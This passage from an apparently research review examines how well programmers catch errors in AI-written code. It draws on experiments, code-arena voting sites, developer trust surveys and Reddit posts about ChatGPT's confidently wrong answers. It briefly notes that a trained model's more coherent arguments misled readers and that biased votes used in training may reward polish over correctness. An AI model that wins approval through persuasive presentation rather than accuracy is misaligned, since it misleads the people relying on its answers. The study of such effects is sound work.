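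Good writing can also be a reasonable sign that an answer is right. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are well written. A well-written answer is then right 70% of the time, so a busy programmer would be sensible to start with it. But if a chatbot writes 95% of its answers well whether they are right or wrong, a well-written one is right only 50% of the time. Programmers who reasonably learned to trust good writing on Stack Overflow could therefore be misled by a chatbot.

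These numbers are invented, and it is not clear how closely polish and correctness go together in real AI answers. There is a hint of a link in the grading by Kabir and colleagues. GPT-3.5 made fewer errors on popular questions, and its answers to them were also wordier, with 84% containing unnecessary material compared with 72% for the least popular questions. These are averages over groups of questions, so they do not show that a long answer is more likely to be right than a short answer to the same question.

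The two accounts differ only in their predictions about wrong answers. Under both, people should accept right answers more often if those answers are well presented.

| If good presentation mainly... | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| makes people trust the answer | Accepted more often | Accepted more often |
| helps people check the answer | Accepted more often | Rejected more often |

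The higher ratings for commented code cannot settle whether presentation sways judgment, and neither can the hardware engineers' view that AI answers were more readable. The useful results come from experiments with known errors, and several of them suggest that clear presentation helps people find mistakes. Developers in Singh and colleagues' study accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex, and students in Wen and colleagues' study missed more errors when the code was less readable. Non-programmers in Virk and Liu's study caught one flaw more often when the explanation had clear steps.

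Other results favour the first account, or at least count against the second. In the assertion experiment, even accurate comments did not help programmers catch wrong assertions, and incomplete comments made them more confident. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the trained model's more coherent arguments also misled readers.

Presentation can probably both help and hinder programmers in detecting errors. Clear structure seems to help when it exposes the part that is wrong, while a fluent explanation may hinder them when it draws attention away from the error or gives reasons they cannot check. This would fit Kabir and colleagues' observation that participants often missed errors they could confirm only by running the code or reading long documentation.

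An experiment could test the effect of polish more directly by giving some programmers a plain version of a wrong answer and others a polished version with the same claims and code. It would also need right answers in both versions to measure false alarms. If programmers missed the errors in 40% of plain wrong answers and 50% of polished ones, researchers would need about 385 judgments of wrong answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five wrong answers per person, that is about 77 programmers per version, and somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

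## Votes, surveys and forum posts from everyday use

People in an experiment lose little if they approve a wrong answer, whereas a programmer at work runs the code and may discover a mistake days after accepting it. Everyday use could therefore reveal errors that nobody would find in a ten-minute test. Most of the evidence comes from websites where people vote on AI answers, from surveys and from forum posts. These sources cover far more people than the experiments, but nobody has independently established which answers were correct, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them.

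### Votes on AI code

Comparison sites show people answers from two AI models and ask which is better. The votes can't show how AI answers compare with human ones, but they may help show whether people prefer the more accurate answer. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such site that also runs the code.

1. The user types a request, such as a web page for a photo gallery, and the site sends it to two AI models without naming them.
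2. The site runs the code from both replies and shows the results only when both are ready, so that a faster model gains no advantage.
3. The user can try out the two programs, edit the code and run it again.
4. The user votes for one reply, a tie or "both bad", and then learns which models wrote them.

The site collected 14,123 conversations in the five months from February 2025. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which code had run. Some votes came from 15 volunteers whom the researchers had asked to vary their requests, so not all the votes reflect everyday use.

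To turn votes into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts how often it will win:

probability that A beats B = e^(strength of A) / (e^(strength of A) + e^(strength of B))

If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.5, A should win about 62% of the time. The calculation counts "both bad" votes as ties, which makes sense for ranking but doesn't distinguish them from other ties. The votes in which users rejected both answers are the most interesting for studying error detection.

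A ranking by votes can differ from a ranking by accuracy even if voters often notice mistakes. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 60%, independently. In 1,000 comparisons, only A is right in about 320 and only B in about 120. Voters who notice half of these differences will choose A 160 times and B 60 times for being right. If they choose B in 60% of the other 780 comparisons because they like its style, B will win by 528 votes to 472.

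Zhuo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that votes depend on more than how the code looks. They had 15 AI models predict the users' votes, first from the code alone and then from the code and its output, such as screenshots or text logs. Thirteen of the 15 predicted better with the output, by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The best model reached 66.2% accuracy with the output, up from 58.7% without it. Picking at random among the two replies and a tie would give about 33%.

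Users therefore seem to have voted partly on what happened when the code ran. For a web page, they may have chosen the prettier one. But the output also helped with requests about algorithms and logic, where appearance should matter less. Zhuo and colleagues call the gains there comparatively small, but their figures give an average of about 6.5 points over the 15 models, compared with about 1 point for web design. This suggests that correctness affects users' votes, but only when they can see it.

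*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects votes inside a code editor, where programmers choose between two suggestions as they work. The choice matters more to them than to visitors to a website, but the tool doesn't run the code for them before they choose. It served over 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected over 11,000 choices. These choices cover only about 0.5% of the suggestions, and those may not be typical.

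The ranking differed from those of other evaluations, and the researchers attribute this to a more realistic mix of tasks. Preferences varied considerably with the type of task but little with the programming language. The difference between the rankings does not measure how often programmers chose faulty code, because a model could also win more votes by being better at programmers' actual tasks. The closest measure comes from the laboratory study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, in which at least two of three developers chose the wrong code in 5.7% of pairs.

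Researchers can also estimate how much a feature such as length affects votes by adding it to the model:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (length of A − length of B)

If c is above zero, longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict. The same method works for headings, lists or other formatting. The method cannot show that voters are making a mistake, because a longer answer may contain something useful. Zhuo and colleagues' main rankings adjust for programming language and the environment where the code runs, but not for length or formatting.

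Biased votes can also affect later models if companies use them in training, as Wen and colleagues' results with Chatbot Arena votes suggest.

### Trust and "almost right" answers

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* asked respondents "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their own workflow. Of the 30,903 people who took part, 14,304 answered this question.

| Answer | Share |
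|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust and reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison is misleading because the answer options had changed. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it, which leaves about a fifth who did neither. Somebody who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87% but could easily have chosen "distrust" a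 year earlier.

Different accounts give the 2025 figure as 29%, 31% or 33%, perhaps because they count different groups of respondents, but they agree that trust had fallen. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives a drop from 43% in 2024 to 33%. Over the same year, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% to 79%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Some of the fall in trust could therefore come from sceptics who had only just started using the tools, rather than from existing users who changed their minds.

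The 2025 survey also asked about problems with AI tools. ADTmag reports that 66% of respondents chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and that 45.2% said debugging AI code takes more time. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 45% for "almost right". This is close to the debugging figure, so somebody may have confused the two.

Even a reliable figure would not give a miss rate, because people can report only the errors they noticed. Suppose two programmers each receive 100 wrong answers. One notices 90 and the other 30, and both tick "almost right". A third who notices none has no reason to tick it. A rise in complaints could therefore mean that AI tools are making more mistakes or that programmers are getting better at finding them.

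Trusting output that is easy to verify, as 48% do, works only if programmers know when they have verified it properly, but participants in the assertion experiment were almost equally confident whether their verdicts were right or wrong. Choosing which tasks to use AI for may protect programmers better. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to write code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Participants in most experiments could not choose the questions, so they may have faced more unfamiliar material than they would at work.

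### How often programmers check

Surveys are more useful for finding out whether programmers check AI answers at all, which the experiments mostly leave out. *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a report in the Japanese trade publication @IT, summarizes a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. The survey covered more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. Although 96% did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). Sonar has an interest in finding that developers check too little, but people also tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the true share could be even lower.

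If programmers skip some checks, they will catch fewer errors than an experiment suggests:

errors caught before use = share of wrong answers checked × detection rate when checking

The detection rate in the assertion experiment was 49%. At that rate, a programmer who checks 80% of wrong answers would catch about 39% of all errors. The 80% is hypothetical, because the survey measured how many people always check, not how much of their code they check. Some of the missed errors will show up when the program runs, but others may not appear for a long time.

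Checking also takes effort. In Sonar's survey, 38% said that AI code is more work to review than code written by people. Stack Overflow reports that 16% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit the site more often to check the source of an AI's answer, a smaller share than the year before. Yet 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI tools to cite their sources. Many programmers may want sources but not check them often.

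JetBrains, which makes programming tools, came closer to comparing AI and human answers by asking developers to compare AI solutions with their own. Its survey had 28,945 respondents, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60% rated the AI's solutions as slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. More experienced developers may notice more faults in AI code, but they probably also write better code, which would produce the same difference even if everyone judged perfectly.

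### What developers wrote on Reddit

People posting on a forum raise whatever matters to them instead of choosing from a survey's list of answers. Li, Mynatt and colleagues (2023), in *Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong*, studied what developers wrote on Reddit about using ChatGPT for programming and how they compared it with Stack Overflow. The researchers revised the paper in 2025, but the posts date from 30 November 2022 to 30 April 2023, the first five months after ChatGPT's release.

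The researchers collected over 4,000 posts, mostly from communities about ChatGPT or programming, and removed irrelevant ones by hand until 1,758 remained. They then read the 100 posts with the most votes and comments, including those comments, and another 100 posts chosen at random. Two researchers labeled recurring ideas in these 200 posts, discussed their disagreements and grouped the labels into themes. The themes come from about 11% of the posts, half of which were chosen for their popularity.

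Developers liked ChatGPT's speed, its clear, detailed explanations, and being able to ask follow-up questions. Many also found it more patient and respectful than Stack Overflow, where they risked rebukes for basic or repeated questions. These advantages don't depend on accuracy, so a programmer could reasonably keep using ChatGPT after catching several mistakes.

Unreliability was one of the most prominent complaints. ChatGPT invented libraries, commands and citations, and users noticed that it gave wrong answers with "calm and assured confidence". It often provided no links to documentation that would let them check its answers. One user wrote that "ChatGPT only helps if you can judge whether its answer is correct", and contrasted this with a Stack Overflow answer that has 50 upvotes, which "you _know_ is correct". Popular Stack Overflow answers can still be wrong or obsolete, but votes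 show that other people have looked at them.

Opinions on accuracy differed. Another user thought ChatGPT's answers, once a person had selected and edited them, were already better than the average answer on Stack Overflow. A program that scores the emotional tone of text from −1 to 1 gave the posts a mildly positive average of 0.22. This score is weak evidence of satisfaction, because people can write cheerfully about ChatGPT's mistakes.

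Li, Mynatt and colleagues propose that programmers ask a chatbot first and post doubtful answers on a forum, where others can vote on them. This would give AI answers the outside check they lack, but the researchers did not test the idea, and Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content rules it out on that site.

### Agreement and conflict with the experiments

The surveys and Reddit posts support the experiments' finding that AI errors often look plausible. In Sonar's survey, 61% of respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks right but isn't reliable. The Reddit posts, though older, are more convincing on this point because users raised it themselves instead of ticking a prewritten statement.

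Programmers express more suspicion of AI code in surveys than they show in experiments. Nearly all of Sonar's respondents had some doubts about AI code, yet participants in the assertion experiment accepted about half of the wrong assertions. The surveys measure a general attitude, and a programmer who distrusts AI may still find nothing wrong with the code in front of her.

The Reddit posts were also more positive than the results of a small laboratory experiment by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which ChatGPT did not make participants more productive than ordinary online resources did, and left them more frustrated. Li, Mynatt and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suggest that people who use ChatGPT for longer learn to get better results from it. But people who gave up on ChatGPT early are probably less likely to post in a community devoted to it, which would make the posts look positive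 even if nobody had learned anything.

Self-selection affects the surveys too, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample and that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Programmers who are happy with chatbots may have stopped visiting, which would make trust look too low. But more than half of the 2026 participants skipped the question about trust, and if people who dislike AI were more likely to skip it, trust would look too high. The mix of respondents also changes from year to year. The share working alone rose from 3.9% to 10.5% between 2025 and 2026, so answers might have differed even if the questions had been identical.

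Forum posts have a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 programmers each receive a wrong answer and half of them notice. If 10% of those who notice post a complaint and 2% of those who don't notice post praise, the forum will have 50 complaints and 10 posts of praise. If the percentages are swapped, it will have 10 complaints and 50 posts of praise, even though the programmers detected the same number of errors.
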